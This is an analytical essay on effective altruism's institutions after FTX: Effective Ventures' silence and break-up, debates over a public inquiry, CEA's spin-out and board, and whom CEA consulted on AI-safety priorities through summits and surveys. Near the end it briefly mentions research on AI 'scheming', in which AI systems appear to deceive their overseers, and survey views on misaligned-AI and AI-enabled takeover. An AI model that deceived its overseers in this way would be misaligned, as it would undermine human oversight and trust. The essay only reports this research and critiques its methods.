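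ConcernedEAs posted "Doing EA Better" in January 2023, when EV's staff and trustees still could not speak freely about FTX. This distorted the argument about reform, because critics were accusing leaders of avoiding scrutiny while the leaders could not explain what they had known or even why they were quiet. Cotton-Barratt and Kagan had promised an explanation in their January announcement, but both left their boards before finishing it. Robinson meant to complete their drafts but prioritized other work. MacAskill tried several times to publish his own account but did not do so until April 2024.

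EV did not clearly explain to its staff that it had relaxed its restrictions on speaking, and some remained too frightened or confused to speak freely. Robinson later judged that the restrictions had badly damaged the movement's ability to understand what had happened and reduced trust in its leaders, though he was still unsure whether they had been a mistake. When EV pressed its lawyers for their reasons, their advice often turned out to be broader than necessary, but the restrictions may also have prevented lawsuits.

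If the projects had been separate charities, each could have decided for itself whether to discuss FTX publicly. Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI had little to gain from a public discussion, while CEA, which served the movement's members, had a lot to gain.

### Kagan's call for a public inquiry

When Kagan resigned in April 2023, EV said she disagreed with the boards' strategy and planned to explain why publicly. She then decided that this would be very hard on her and change nothing. A year later she gave a short account in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), writing that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, and that they had shown no interest in reforms or investigations after the fraud came out.

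Kagan supported the decisions to repay FTX's estate and break up EV, but she wanted outsiders to investigate the movement's mistakes over FTX and publish the results. She also wanted the movement to settle who led it, if anyone did, and what they were responsible for. She thought CEA was a natural choice to do both. Her criticism deserves attention because she had been on a board during the worst months. But she named no one and released no documents, so readers could not check it without the kind of inquiry she wanted.

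Bensinger made the fullest case for an inquiry in the comments. He argued that people who pieced together the story at dinner parties would tend to accept whatever version made their friends look good. He thought an inquiry could show how warnings had spread, where they had stopped, and which organizations had handled them well, without anyone having to assume wickedness. He accepted that some people would face unfair criticism as a result, but thought a movement that tried to influence the whole world owed others that much openness.

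Someone involved in the response to FTX told Bensinger that no inquiry had taken place because leaders were exhausted, lawyers were telling everyone to keep quiet, old promises of confidentiality covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court could have demanded the investigators' notes. The same person said that many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting. The practical obstacles are believable, but the last reason is a poor one, because the people who needed an inquiry were those who didn't already know what had happened.

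One commenter doubted that studying the warnings would help prevent another fraud. The commenter argued that a bank that relied on its executives hearing rumors would have terrible controls, and that improving the flow of rumors would not fix them. Others replied that the weakness of relying on rumors was a lesson worth establishing, since the movement still did so and had little incentive to find a better method. Another reader objected to the word "rumor" for firsthand reports of dishonesty from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried.

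One commenter in the discussion had a good answer to the point that professional investors had missed the fraud too. An investor loses the same money whether a company is crooked or merely unsuccessful, so it may not be worth paying much to tell the difference. A charity can keep a donation from a company that later fails honestly, but a gift of stolen money can bring legal claims and disgrace. Charities therefore have more reason than investors to ask a very large donor for proper audits. The commenter added that FTX's audit reports gave no opinion on its internal financial controls, which anyone who read them could have seen.

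### Robinson's case against one

In October 2024, Robinson explained why he did not think EV or CEA should pay for a public investigation. He said an inquiry could aim to restore trust by finding out who had known what, or to improve the movement's practices by studying how its systems had failed, but he expected it to achieve neither.

Journalists, prosecutors and members had already published a great deal, so an investigator would need private information to add much. The people who had it risked lawsuits or public anger if they talked. They would probably insist on anonymity and vague wording, and an inquiry without public evidence would convince few doubters. Skeptics would not believe an investigator from the movement, while an outsider might misunderstand it. After paying for Mintz, Robinson thought there were better uses for the money. He also feared that publicizing ordinary errors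 of judgment would make future leaders too timid.

Confidentiality does conflict with credibility, especially for private conversations from 2018, but much less so for facts that organizations can check in their own files. Bankman-Fried had once been a trustee of the charity that became EV, had worked briefly for CEA and had been among its largest donors before he founded Alameda. An anonymous forum user who collected the public evidence in 2024 found only one acknowledgment by a leader that Bankman-Fried had been on the board, in a footnote to MacAskill's reflections that April. A chronology of such ties would have cost far less than $750,000 and would not have required anyone to break a confidence.

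Robinson was also in an awkward position to decide whether to investigate. He had joined EV after the collapse and bore no responsibility for its earlier decisions, but he led CEA and EV's American charity, both of which an inquiry would have examined. His argument that insiders lack the credibility to investigate also applies to an insider's decision not to investigate. He did invite people to share what they knew, and EV's policy no longer prevented them, but this left disclosure to the people with the least reason to volunteer.

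### New trustees, same appointing power

In the Washington Post, Robinson described the replacement of trustees and staff leaders as part of EV's institutional reform. Oliver Habryka disputed the claim about staff leaders, saying he knew of none whom EV had dismissed over FTX. The board turnover had several causes, including exhaustion, recusals, a misconduct case and Kagan's protest. Kagan's departure is a poor example of reform, since she left partly because she thought there was too little reform.

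Replacing trustees can improve a board, but it only changes who holds power. Quirk, Rose and Gruban could take part in decisions that Beckstead and MacAskill had to avoid, and they did not have to defend choices made in 2022. To disperse power, EV would have had to let more people act without the boards' approval, or give someone outside the boards a say in who sat on them. In October 2024 the two boards had seven seats between them, one fewer than when FTX failed.

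Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) shows that the basis of the British board's authority had changed little by the middle of that year. Existing trustees still chose new ones by vote, as they do at many charities. If a trustee opposed a resolution, the board usually postponed it for further discussion. Open Philanthropy still provided most of the charity's funding, and several of its grantmakers worked closely with the charity. The trustees considered losing this funding one of the charity's main risks, and expected Open Philanthropy to give them ample warning before it stopped funding a project.

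In 2026, Effective Ventures still listed Rose as a British trustee while he worked as a program officer for the same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving. Quirk had also joined the American board, alongside Robinson and Miriam Rodgers, and so sat on both boards, as Beckstead had in 2022.

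## The break-up of Effective Ventures and the independent CEA

In November 2023, a year after FTX failed, the British board of Effective Ventures (EV) resolved to turn every project it sponsored into an independent entity. Zach Robinson announced the plan for both EV charities in *EV updates* on 13 December. He called it a step to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem" and said it would take one to two years. The trustees would give up most of their power. William MacAskill had predicted in June that about half of the projects would leave, but under the plan all of them would, and EV would take on no new ones.

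### Paying back FTX

Robinson announced a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate in the same post. The estate's managers were collecting money for FTX's creditors and could sue charities that had received gifts from FTX. EV's two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The money had come either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the payment and supported it, so EV could promise that new donations would not go to FTX's creditors.

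A reader calculated that the 2022 gifts made up about 90 percent of what EV had received from FTX. If so, EV kept about $3 million in older gifts. Another reader pointed out that these dated from 2018 and 2019, and that the ones recent enough to reclaim were too small to be worth a lawsuit.

Robinson said the break-up could begin now that EV considered the matter resolved. Waiting made sense because creditors who still had a claim on EV's money might have objected if EV had moved it into new charities.

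### One claim, eleven projects

Because EV's projects shared a legal entity, a claim against any one of them was a claim against the charity that housed them all.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of 11 projects has an independent 2 percent chance per year of attracting a claim large enough to endanger its charity. A project with its own charity faces a 2 percent risk. A project that shares a charity with the other ten is in danger if any of them attracts such a claim, and the chance of that is

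1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

The 2 percent figure is invented, but the difference stays close to tenfold as long as the individual risks are small. Separating the projects limits how many of them each claim can affect, though it doesn't make claims less frequent.

The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, for two reasons. A large charity may survive a claim that would ruin a small one. The FTX claims were also not independent, since one donor had given to many organizations. If several EV projects had taken FTX's money as separate charities, each would have needed its own lawyers and settlement. Separation would have most helped the projects that received nothing from FTX.

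Projects also differed in how much legal risk they created and how much they could tolerate. One commenter on the announcement said that Giving What We Can and EA Funds passed on large sums of other people's money and so had reason to be cautious, while CEA's community health team created more legal risk than most. That team handles accusations against individuals, who might sue. Another commenter concluded that when such different organizations share a legal entity, either some must be too careful or others must accept too much risk. EV's restrictions on talking about FTX were an example of excessive caution.

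### The other reasons for breaking up

Robinson explained in October 2024 that most of the projects had told EV they wanted to leave. He also thought that a charity holding a lot of money was a tempting target for lawsuits, and that each project would get more attention from its own board than from volunteers who supervised all of them. Running parallel charities in Britain and the United States, each with its own board and chief executive, had slowed every decision.

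One reader of the December announcement suspected that the Charity Commission, whose inquiry was still open, had influenced the decision. Rob Gledhill of EV replied that the Commission had not encouraged the break-up and that the decision was not based on anything EV expected the Commission to do. The reader then crossed out the comment. The Commission's report the following May was mostly favorable about the trustees' handling of the crisis and gave no reason to doubt Gledhill.

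These are good reasons for a break-up, but they are about risk and administration. Robinson expected separate organizations to be more resilient and freer to pursue their own goals. He did not argue that members of the movement should have more control over them.

### Where the projects went

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) and the projects' own announcements give most of the dates.

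| Project | Departure from EV | New legal form | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | Separate charities in Britain and the United States, with a Canadian one planned | Zuber Nosimohomed chairs the British board and sits on the American one, as does Seth Holoweiko |
| Longview Philanthropy | By October 2024 | Independent of EV | Not named in EV's accounts |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 | Independent of EV | Not named in EV's accounts |
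| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | A British nonprofit company and a registered charity | Five directors for the company, separate trustees for the charity |
| EA Funds | None of its own; merged with CEA on 1 July 2025 | Part of CEA | None of its own |
| CEA | Still in EV in early 2026, aiming to leave by the middle of the year | New structure with a single chief executive | Five members planned; EV's trustees until it leaves |

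Two smaller projects left in 2025. Forethought, which studies how to handle a rapid transition to very advanced AI, left in February. Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, left in April.

Giving What We Can reported soon after leaving EV that it had more control over its operations and a governance structure better suited to its mission. An organization that has just spent months separating is likely to be pleased with the result, but EV's trustees could in fact no longer dismiss Giving What We Can's director or reject its budget.

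The new boards were not necessarily independent of one another. 80,000 Hours (2025) named seven people when it announced its two boards. Four of them worked for the movement's main funder, for EV, or for an organization that had been part of EV. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, Anna Weldon was CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV trustee, Susan Shi was EV's general counsel and about to move to CEA, and Katie Hearsum was chief operating officer of Longview. The other three came from the British government's AI Security Institute, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models.

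One reader of the 2023 announcement had proposed that no one hold a leadership or board position in more than one of the movement's organizations, to spread power and reduce the damage one person's bad judgment could do. Another reader agreed with the direction but thought the seats would be hard to fill. A small organization needs a board of about five and a large one needs 9 to 11, so a movement with many independent organizations has several hundred seats to fill, some of them with lawyers, accountants and experienced managers. A break-up adds to the number of boards, which makes such a rule more useful but also harder to follow.

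EV had trouble filling just seven or eight board seats. If the same few dozen willing people join all the new boards, the organizations will be legally separate but will still get much the same advice. Even so, 80,000 Hours now has a board that can concentrate on it, and a scandal at CEA would force one or two 80,000 Hours board members to withdraw from a decision instead of putting 80,000 Hours' money at risk.

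### Wytham Abbey and the slow end of EV

The sale of Wytham Abbey, EV's manor near Oxford, is the clearest example of how a funder could influence EV without having legal control of it. Open Philanthropy had recommended £17.3 million in grants to buy, renovate and run the manor as a conference venue. In the forum thread *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*, Open Philanthropy explained that the idea had looked attractive when FTX was promising huge sums and money seemed plentiful. It had agreed with EV beforehand that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough, and had recently done so.

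Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* gives a slightly different sequence, in which the board decided to sell the house "after input from the Abbey's major donors". Both accounts can be accurate, because only the trustees could sell the house, but they had little reason to keep a venue that its main backer would no longer pay to run.

EV had paid about £15 million for Wytham Abbey in 2022. The forum post *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey?* used that figure to calculate how many years of work the money could pay for at small organizations short of funds. EV first listed the Abbey at the original price, then cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts, and sold it for £6 million in November 2025. EV wrote off £8.6 million. It had promised the proceeds to high-impact charities but decided in May 2024 to spend some of the money on its own general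 costs. Open Philanthropy's description of the grants had allowed for this.

EV's own closure also took longer than planned. Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* (April 2024) reported that the British charity intended to wind down in 2025. In its latest accounts, signed in January 2026, the charity expected to do so "in 2026 or beyond". Its average number of employees had fallen from 109 to 68 in a year, and its income from £31.7 million to £12.1 million.

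By early 2026 CEA was the only project left at Effective Ventures, the charity founded to house 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

It is unclear whether CEA had left EV by late 2026. In November, CEA's *Meet the team* page listed an employee who "previously" worked on the spin-out from EV. EV's former head of finance and the American charity's former general counsel had also joined CEA's staff. This suggests that the spin-out was finished or nearly so, but staff can change employers well before the legal transfer is complete.

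### CEA grows before it leaves

CEA announced its own departure from Effective Ventures in January 2024. It said in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it expected to carry out its mission better with its own legal entities and operations team. Two years later, Robinson and his chief of staff reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) that the spin-out had "taken longer than planned".

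CEA absorbed other parts of EV. It merged with EA Funds in July 2025, and in August it took over Trajan House, the Oxford office that several of the movement's organizations share. Its core staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025, with nine people joining from EV's operations team and four from EA Funds. Its operating costs rose 7 percent to $21.8 million, and almost all of the increase came from the two projects it had taken over.

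The merger with EA Funds reversed an earlier separation. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, EA Funds and Giving What We Can stopped reporting to CEA's executive director in December 2020 and began operating under their own leaders, though they still shared CEA's board and operational support. 80,000 Hours already worked this way. Five years later, Giving What We Can was fully independent and EA Funds was again under CEA's chief executive.

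CEA wanted the merger with EA Funds partly to make the movement less dependent on a single funder. EA Funds collects money from many donors, and its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three funds were in maintenance mode until CEA could hire people to lead them. If CEA raises much more money from new donors, the merger may make the movement's funding less concentrated while giving CEA's staff and the fund managers they appoint control over more of how it is spent.

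A reader of the 2026 report asked why CEA was still leaving EV when it was the only project left. CEA replied that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in each country, while its new structure would need only one. Independence would therefore put more executive authority over CEA in one person's hands. This is sensible for an organization of 66 people, but it shows that a spin-out does not always decentralize.

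### Who appoints CEA's board

Robinson planned for CEA to have five board members once it was independent. Until then, it answers to EV's boards, which still choose their own members. In 2026 Robinson was one of three trustees on the American board. He planned to recuse himself from deciding the terms of CEA's departure, which would leave only Lincoln Quirk and Miriam Rodgers to decide for that board.

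A five-member board for CEA alone would be a clear improvement, because it could handle recusals better and its members would supervise only one organization.

Ordinary members currently have no formal say, and Robinson's plan for five board members would not have given them one. A new charity has to write a new constitution, so the spin-out was an unusually easy time to adopt Michael Plant's proposal that paying members elect some or all of the trustees. EV's trustees would have lost nothing, since they were giving up CEA anyway.

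In the discussion of *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, a critic quoted CEA's view that the community is its "team, not its customers", and that CEA's main goal is to improve the world, not to satisfy members. The critic disagreed with both claims but welcomed EV's new trustees and CEA's move toward independence.

The analogy leaves open who should choose the board. A charity for the homeless can let its volunteers elect trustees even though it exists to help people outside the organization. CEA could reasonably argue that members might vote for services they enjoy over work that helps others more. But if members are a team without a vote, their main way of correcting a bad manager is to leave.

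### What separation cost

Before the break-up, a single operations team, EV Ops, served all of Effective Ventures' projects. It began as two people at CEA, grew to support 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and EA Funds, and by 2022 was seeking more projects. Each project could hire staff and receive tax-deductible donations in two countries without having to learn either country's laws.

CEA had to rebuild much of this for itself. Its operations team grew from 5 people to 16 in 2025 and now handles CEA's finance, legal work, recruitment and property. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, paid some of the cost. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to EV's British charity for CEA's separation alone, and mentions a second grant to the American charity.

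EV also became less efficient as projects left. Its British charity's support costs rose from about £67,000 to £74,000 per employee working directly on a project, because many of the costs of running a charity don't shrink with its staff. These figures exclude a one-off loss on the disposal of assets.

Separation costs that CEA can afford could cripple a small project. Non-Trivial spent about £560,000 in its last full year at EV, and a separation as expensive as CEA's would have cost more than half of that. Non-Trivial's actual costs were presumably much lower. Still, Robinson acknowledged that small organizations would find it hardest to run their own operations. One commenter thought some of the new charities could avoid a double British and American structure by setting up a simple "Friends of" organization to collect donations in the other country.

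### Would a dedicated sponsor have been better?

Some readers thought EV was drawing too broad a conclusion from its own troubles. One argued that fiscal sponsorship is useful but belongs in an organization that does little else, with a board that has the time and skill to supervise projects. EV's board had included some of the most prominent people in effective altruism, so a scandal at any project could damage the whole movement's reputation. Every project was also exposed to scandals among the movement's leaders.

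Robinson largely agreed. He saw demand for a new sponsor, encouraged somebody competent to set one up, and thought this would be easier than repairing EV. He also wanted projects to consider sponsors outside the movement, which would have no stake in its internal disputes.

A dedicated sponsor would fix the problem of overcommitted, famous trustees, but not, by itself, the problem of shared liability. Another reader asked why EV couldn't copy Alphabet, Google's parent company. A commenter answered that companies like Alphabet usually own legally distinct subsidiaries, so a claim against one normally doesn't reach the parent or the other subsidiaries, as long as each is actually run as a separate company. To meet this standard, projects would need their own boards, accounts and formalities, and would lose much of the convenience of sponsorship.

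Whether a project should share a legal entity with others probably depends on its size. CEA and 80,000 Hours had dozens of staff, large budgets and enough public attention to justify their own lawyers and boards. A new project with three employees could reasonably accept some shared risk in order to start next month, especially if its sponsor housed only projects with similar risks. EV closed without a successor, which solved the problem of shared risk for established organizations but left newer ones to look for another sponsor.

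### Control before and after

| | November 2022 | After most projects had left |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Seven people on two boards answered for about a dozen projects | At least six projects answer to their own boards |
| Board overlap | Every project had the same trustees | Boards differ, but some share people with CEA, Longview and Open Philanthropy |
| Funding | Most of it came from a few very large donors | Open Philanthropy still supplied most of the British charity's money in 2025 |
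| Strategy | Directors mostly made their own plans | They still do, while CEA claims a larger role in setting common goals |

The largest change was in legal control. Before the break-up, majorities on two small boards could in principle have replaced the head of every project. Doing so now would require persuading a different set of people at each organization.

Funding changed much less. Open Philanthropy's share of donations and grants to EV's British charity rose from 47 percent in the year to June 2024 to 63 percent in the following year. Most of that increase came from the departure of Giving What We Can, whose website had brought in about £8 million from the public for other charities. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's share was about two-thirds in both years. Separate legal entities protect organizations from each other's lawsuits, but if several of them depend on the same funder,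 a change in that funder's priorities can still hurt them all.

Strategy was already fairly decentralized, because the larger projects had chosen their own plans since at least 2020. CEA has since moved in the other direction. MacAskill had left open whether a new director should split or rename it, and Robinson decided against both. In its 2025 strategy, CEA committed to operating as "one CEA" instead of breaking up. It also took on more responsibility for the whole movement, including a leading role in setting common goals and coordinating other organizations. Rebecca Kagan had wanted somebody to accept responsibility for leading effective altruism. CEA was now offering to do much of this, though the organizations that had left EV did not have to follow its lead.

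## Who was invited to discuss AI safety priorities, 2023 to 2026

CEA's offer to help set common goals matters most in AI safety. Effective altruists dominate that field but are a small share of the people working on global health or animal welfare, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Strategy in such a field becomes more pluralistic if the people consulted hold a wider range of views, if projects can turn to several funders who judge independently, and if groups can act on unpopular plans without one circle's approval. A field can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. A dominant funder could invite its harshest critics to a retreat every year and still reject all their proposals. Ten new donors who rely on the same adviser add money but no independent judgment. A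 protest group may need nobody's permission to act, yet never be consulted by the people who set priorities.

The best public evidence on the range of views comes from CEA's Summit on Existential Security and from two surveys that CEA ran alongside its private meetings.

### A larger meeting and a wider search for guests

On 27 January 2023, ten days after ConcernedEAs posted "Doing EA Better", CEA's events team announced a new invite-only event. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) described a residential meeting of about 160 people who worked on existential risks, directly or in supporting roles such as grantmaking. The event would be about three times the size of the previous year's Coordination Forum and a tenth the size of EA Global, the movement's main conference. CEA wanted to test whether a bigger event could offer what people valued in small retreats.

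Labenz and Thomson hoped that attendees would discuss topics too broad or too new for any one research group, change their minds where necessary, and leave with better strategies. Sessions near the end would help them make specific plans. Labenz and Thomson also wanted to introduce people to each other. CEA's evaluations of earlier retreats had indicated that guests with few connections to the movement's core often gained the most.

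CEA had a committee of eight advisers choose some guests for their work and for how useful they might be to other attendees. It also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known elsewhere in the community. This was an attempt to reach beyond the organizers' own acquaintances, who had filled much of the guest list at the early Leaders Forums.

Personal recommendations save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently picked members for a new team, told Transformer that considering someone he already knew was far easier than vetting a stranger. But recommendations add variety only if people know others who disagree with them. Suppose that one recommender in ten holds a minority view about AI, and that 80 percent of each recommender's contacts share the recommender's view. The minority's share of the suggested guests is then

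0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

which is a large improvement on 10 percent. If 95 percent of contacts agree with the recommender, the share is only 14 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the method may work badly in a field where many people live, work and socialize with each other.

Labenz and Thomson did not name the committee, the recommenders or the guests, or say how many invitations came from each source. They said Isaac Dunn and Owen Cotton-Barratt were helping with the program. Cotton-Barratt gave up any role in decisions about the Summit on 11 February, the day he left EV's British board. One reader was grateful for the announcement because such events had often seemed secretive. CEA did not promise to publish as much about every event.

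### Nineteen experts on effective altruism

Before the Coordination Forum of September 2023, three CEA staff members, Justen, Base and Li, asked specialists in AI safety how their field should relate to effective altruism. They sent a survey to 54 people at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 19 answered. Of those, 11 did technical work and 11 worked on governance, including three who did both.

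Most respondents wanted more distance from effective altruism. They thought most organizations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. A majority favored separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism at the top 20 universities, but respondents were unsure about separate groups at the top 100 or separate offices. Those who worked on governance felt most strongly that the field should include many more people with no interest in effective altruism.

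Yet most also believed that contact with effective altruism improved people's work on AI safety by encouraging careful reasoning and sensible priorities. The drawbacks they mentioned were the movement's cultish associations and its tendency to steer promising researchers toward abstract or unproductive work.

They disagreed much more about money and timing. CEA told them to assume that AI safety received 30 percent of the movement's talent and money, then asked what share it should receive over the next year or two. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 100 percent. Around eight people favored a steady pace because they expected to have just as much influence in five or ten years. Four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important, and about five saw a chance to affect policy within months.

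Justen and colleagues warned that the answers came from experts whom experienced CEA employees knew well, and that CEA was less likely to know people who thought effective altruism made AI safety work worse. This weakens the experts' favorable verdict on the movement but makes their wish for more distance from it more convincing, since CEA's acquaintances are probably unusually friendly to the brand.

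Thirty-five of the 54 people didn't answer. If ten of the 19 who did, the smallest possible majority, wanted organizations to drop the brand, the share among all 54 could be anywhere from 19 to 83 percent, depending on the views of the rest.

All 19 were worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that research on such risks often meets with skepticism, even from experts. CEA reasonably left skeptics out because it was asking how to do the work, not whether to do it. But surveys limited to people who already consider a danger serious can't be used to judge how serious it is.

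### What attendees thought in February 2026

In February 2026, before that year's Summit, CEA surveyed attendees about existential risk, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the best use of resources. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. CEA published a report on the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the report, and staff checked it. One reader who had never heard of the Summit searched for it and found nothing else about the 2026 meeting.

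| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

Nine people put the risk at 70 percent or higher. Respondents defined "disempowerment" differently, so two people could give the same number while expecting very different futures. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought humans might well lose power for good, and added that this would not necessarily make the future bad. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few human values survived.

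Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates.

CEA also asked whether people tackling existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, 0.78, went to AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for instance by creating a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73 percent) wanted more effort on this. Work on making the future better, rather than only ensuring humanity survives, averaged 0.51.

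Takeover by a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14. That is close to zero, since the standard error would be 1/√59, or 0.13, if a typical answer differed from the average by about one point. The negative average is therefore less surprising than it first seems, even though this danger originally drew longtermists to AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned toward spending less.

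The question was also about changes, not totals. Suppose misalignment gets 60 percent of the field's resources and human takeover gets 5 percent. Someone who wants to move five percentage points from misalignment to human takeover still thinks misalignment deserves more than five times as much. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who has been a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suspected that respondents had read the question differently. Some might have voted for more of everything, while others might have assumed a fixed budget and had to mark something down.

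Respondents could then choose, from 14 fields of work, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15 percent.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained in 2021 that the field gave too little weight to political control over AI. In a survey five years later, people whom CEA had invited rated political work above technical research as a place for additional resources. This considerable change in priorities doesn't show that CEA was consulting different people, since the same circle could have changed its mind. Cremer and Kemp also wanted people to consider stopping or delaying AI, which the survey didn't list as a separate problem. One respondent asked for it to be added and would have marked it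 "much more".

### Memos, votes and selection

CEA had called the respondents "leaders and key thinkers" in existential risk and AI safety. Kulveit objected that this gave a false impression of the field. In his account, CEA had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central advocates of those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then ranked highest in the poll.

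Kulveit associated these ideas with effective altruism, Constellation (a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley) and Trajan House (CEA's Oxford office). He guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

Ollie Rodriguez of CEA, who had helped run the 2023 expert survey under the name Ollie Base, accepted the point about selection because the event was about existential risk. He also confirmed that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos. But CEA had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners did very well, while some of CEA's early picks did worse. Rodriguez thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before opening the memos,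 though he didn't have full data.

He was probably right that the memos did not create the majority. If half the respondents would have wanted more work on human takeover anyway, and half read the memos before answering, 96 percent of the readers would have had to vote for more to bring the total to 73 percent. The memos could still have raised the figure by a few points. CEA could check this by comparing responses from before and after the memos appeared, if it recorded when each person answered.

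Selection is a bigger problem, and the votes on the memos don't solve it, because the voters were the same invited people. If the guests represent 30 percent of the field, as Kulveit guesses, the share of the field that wants more work on human takeover could be anywhere from 22 to 92 percent. The survey is a reasonable guide to what people at the Summit thought, if those who withheld their answers didn't think very differently, but views elsewhere in the field could differ widely.

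The Summit's guests seem to have differed from other AI researchers. One commenter compared their forecasts with a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The middle half of the survey's estimates for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, while the middle half at the Summit covered only five years. The definitions differed, and two years of progress had made earlier dates more believable, but the commenter thought the choice of respondents explained most of the gap.

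The larger group may still have been wrong. AI has continued to advance quickly, and a narrow group can be better informed than a broad one, though its members are also more likely to be wrong about the same things.

### Five other camps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had joined effective altruism more than a decade earlier and had since disengaged, thought Rodriguez had missed Kulveit's point. An event on existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it, but many of them do not share the outlook of Constellation or Trajan House. Ngo listed five such groups:

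- people around MIRI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did much to start the field
- the Pause AI movement
- academic researchers in machine learning
- a loosely defined group, including himself and Kulveit, concerned with politics, society and the interaction of many AI systems
- people around Anthropic, who he said were more favorable than the Summit's core circle to racing to build AI

In *aog's Shortform*, aog divides these groups differently. MIRI and Pause AI are in one intellectual scene, united by a high estimate of the danger and a wish to pause or stop development, while Anthropic and Constellation are in another, which works on practical technical methods. If this grouping is better, guests from Anthropic would add less variety than Ngo's list implies. Ngo later described Anthropic as the implicit center of effective altruism in culture, money and leadership, so it is a doubtful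 example of an outside view.

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups had decent representation at the Summit, but didn't say which ones or whether that was enough. This is one person's impression, but it is some evidence against the idea that everyone there belonged to one faction. It is also consistent with the survey, in which one person wanted a pause, and with the memos, whose writers disagreed about how well efforts to align AI were going.

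Ngo had expected roughly that answer and proposed the stricter test of whether CEA had invited the strongest critics of the prevailing view from each group. He suggested Holly Elmore for Pause AI, Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for MIRI's circle, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for academic machine learning. He didn't know who had been invited but expected a middling score.

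His test is a good way to choose people for a discussion, since ten Pause AI supporters who mostly agree with the hosts may contribute less than one who thinks the hosts' plans are dangerous. The test would be a poor way to choose people for a survey, because the loudest critics in each camp are not typical of it either. Ngo's separate objection to the survey was that each camp contained only a few real intellectual leaders, so an average over a meeting as large as the Summit couldn't show what those leaders believed.

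Academics may be especially hard to include because both they and the rest of the field have added to the distance between them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed work on AI alignment as very fringe. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

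Transformer also quoted a group of researchers who saw a danger of groupthink in studies of "scheming", where AI systems appear to deceive the people in charge of them. They compared these studies to research on language in apes 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. They took the risk from AI seriously but thought a close-knit group of authors worried about that risk might over-interpret their results. An outside critic at the Summit might catch this kind of error.

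Ngo's list did not cover every gap. A commenter on the survey observed that people who worry about AI's present harms but doubt that AGI is near often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a meeting on existential security.

### Influence beyond the guest list

CEA wrote in *CEA is hiring for a Chief of Staff, Events Team* (2025) that the Summit "leads the field for coordinating senior stakeholders in AI Safety". An earlier CEA job advertisement, *AI Special Projects Lead / Head of AI Special Projects*, credited the Summit with new projects, research collaborations, funding relationships and better coordination on strategy. By 2026, CEA had an AI Events team that ran the Summit and related "high-trust" meetings, according to the advertisement *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team*.

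An employer has good reason to praise its own events to applicants, so these statements are weak evidence of how much difference the Summit made. Guests could get to know funders there, as at the Coordination Forum, but no public evidence seems to link the 2026 survey to any particular grant or change of plan.

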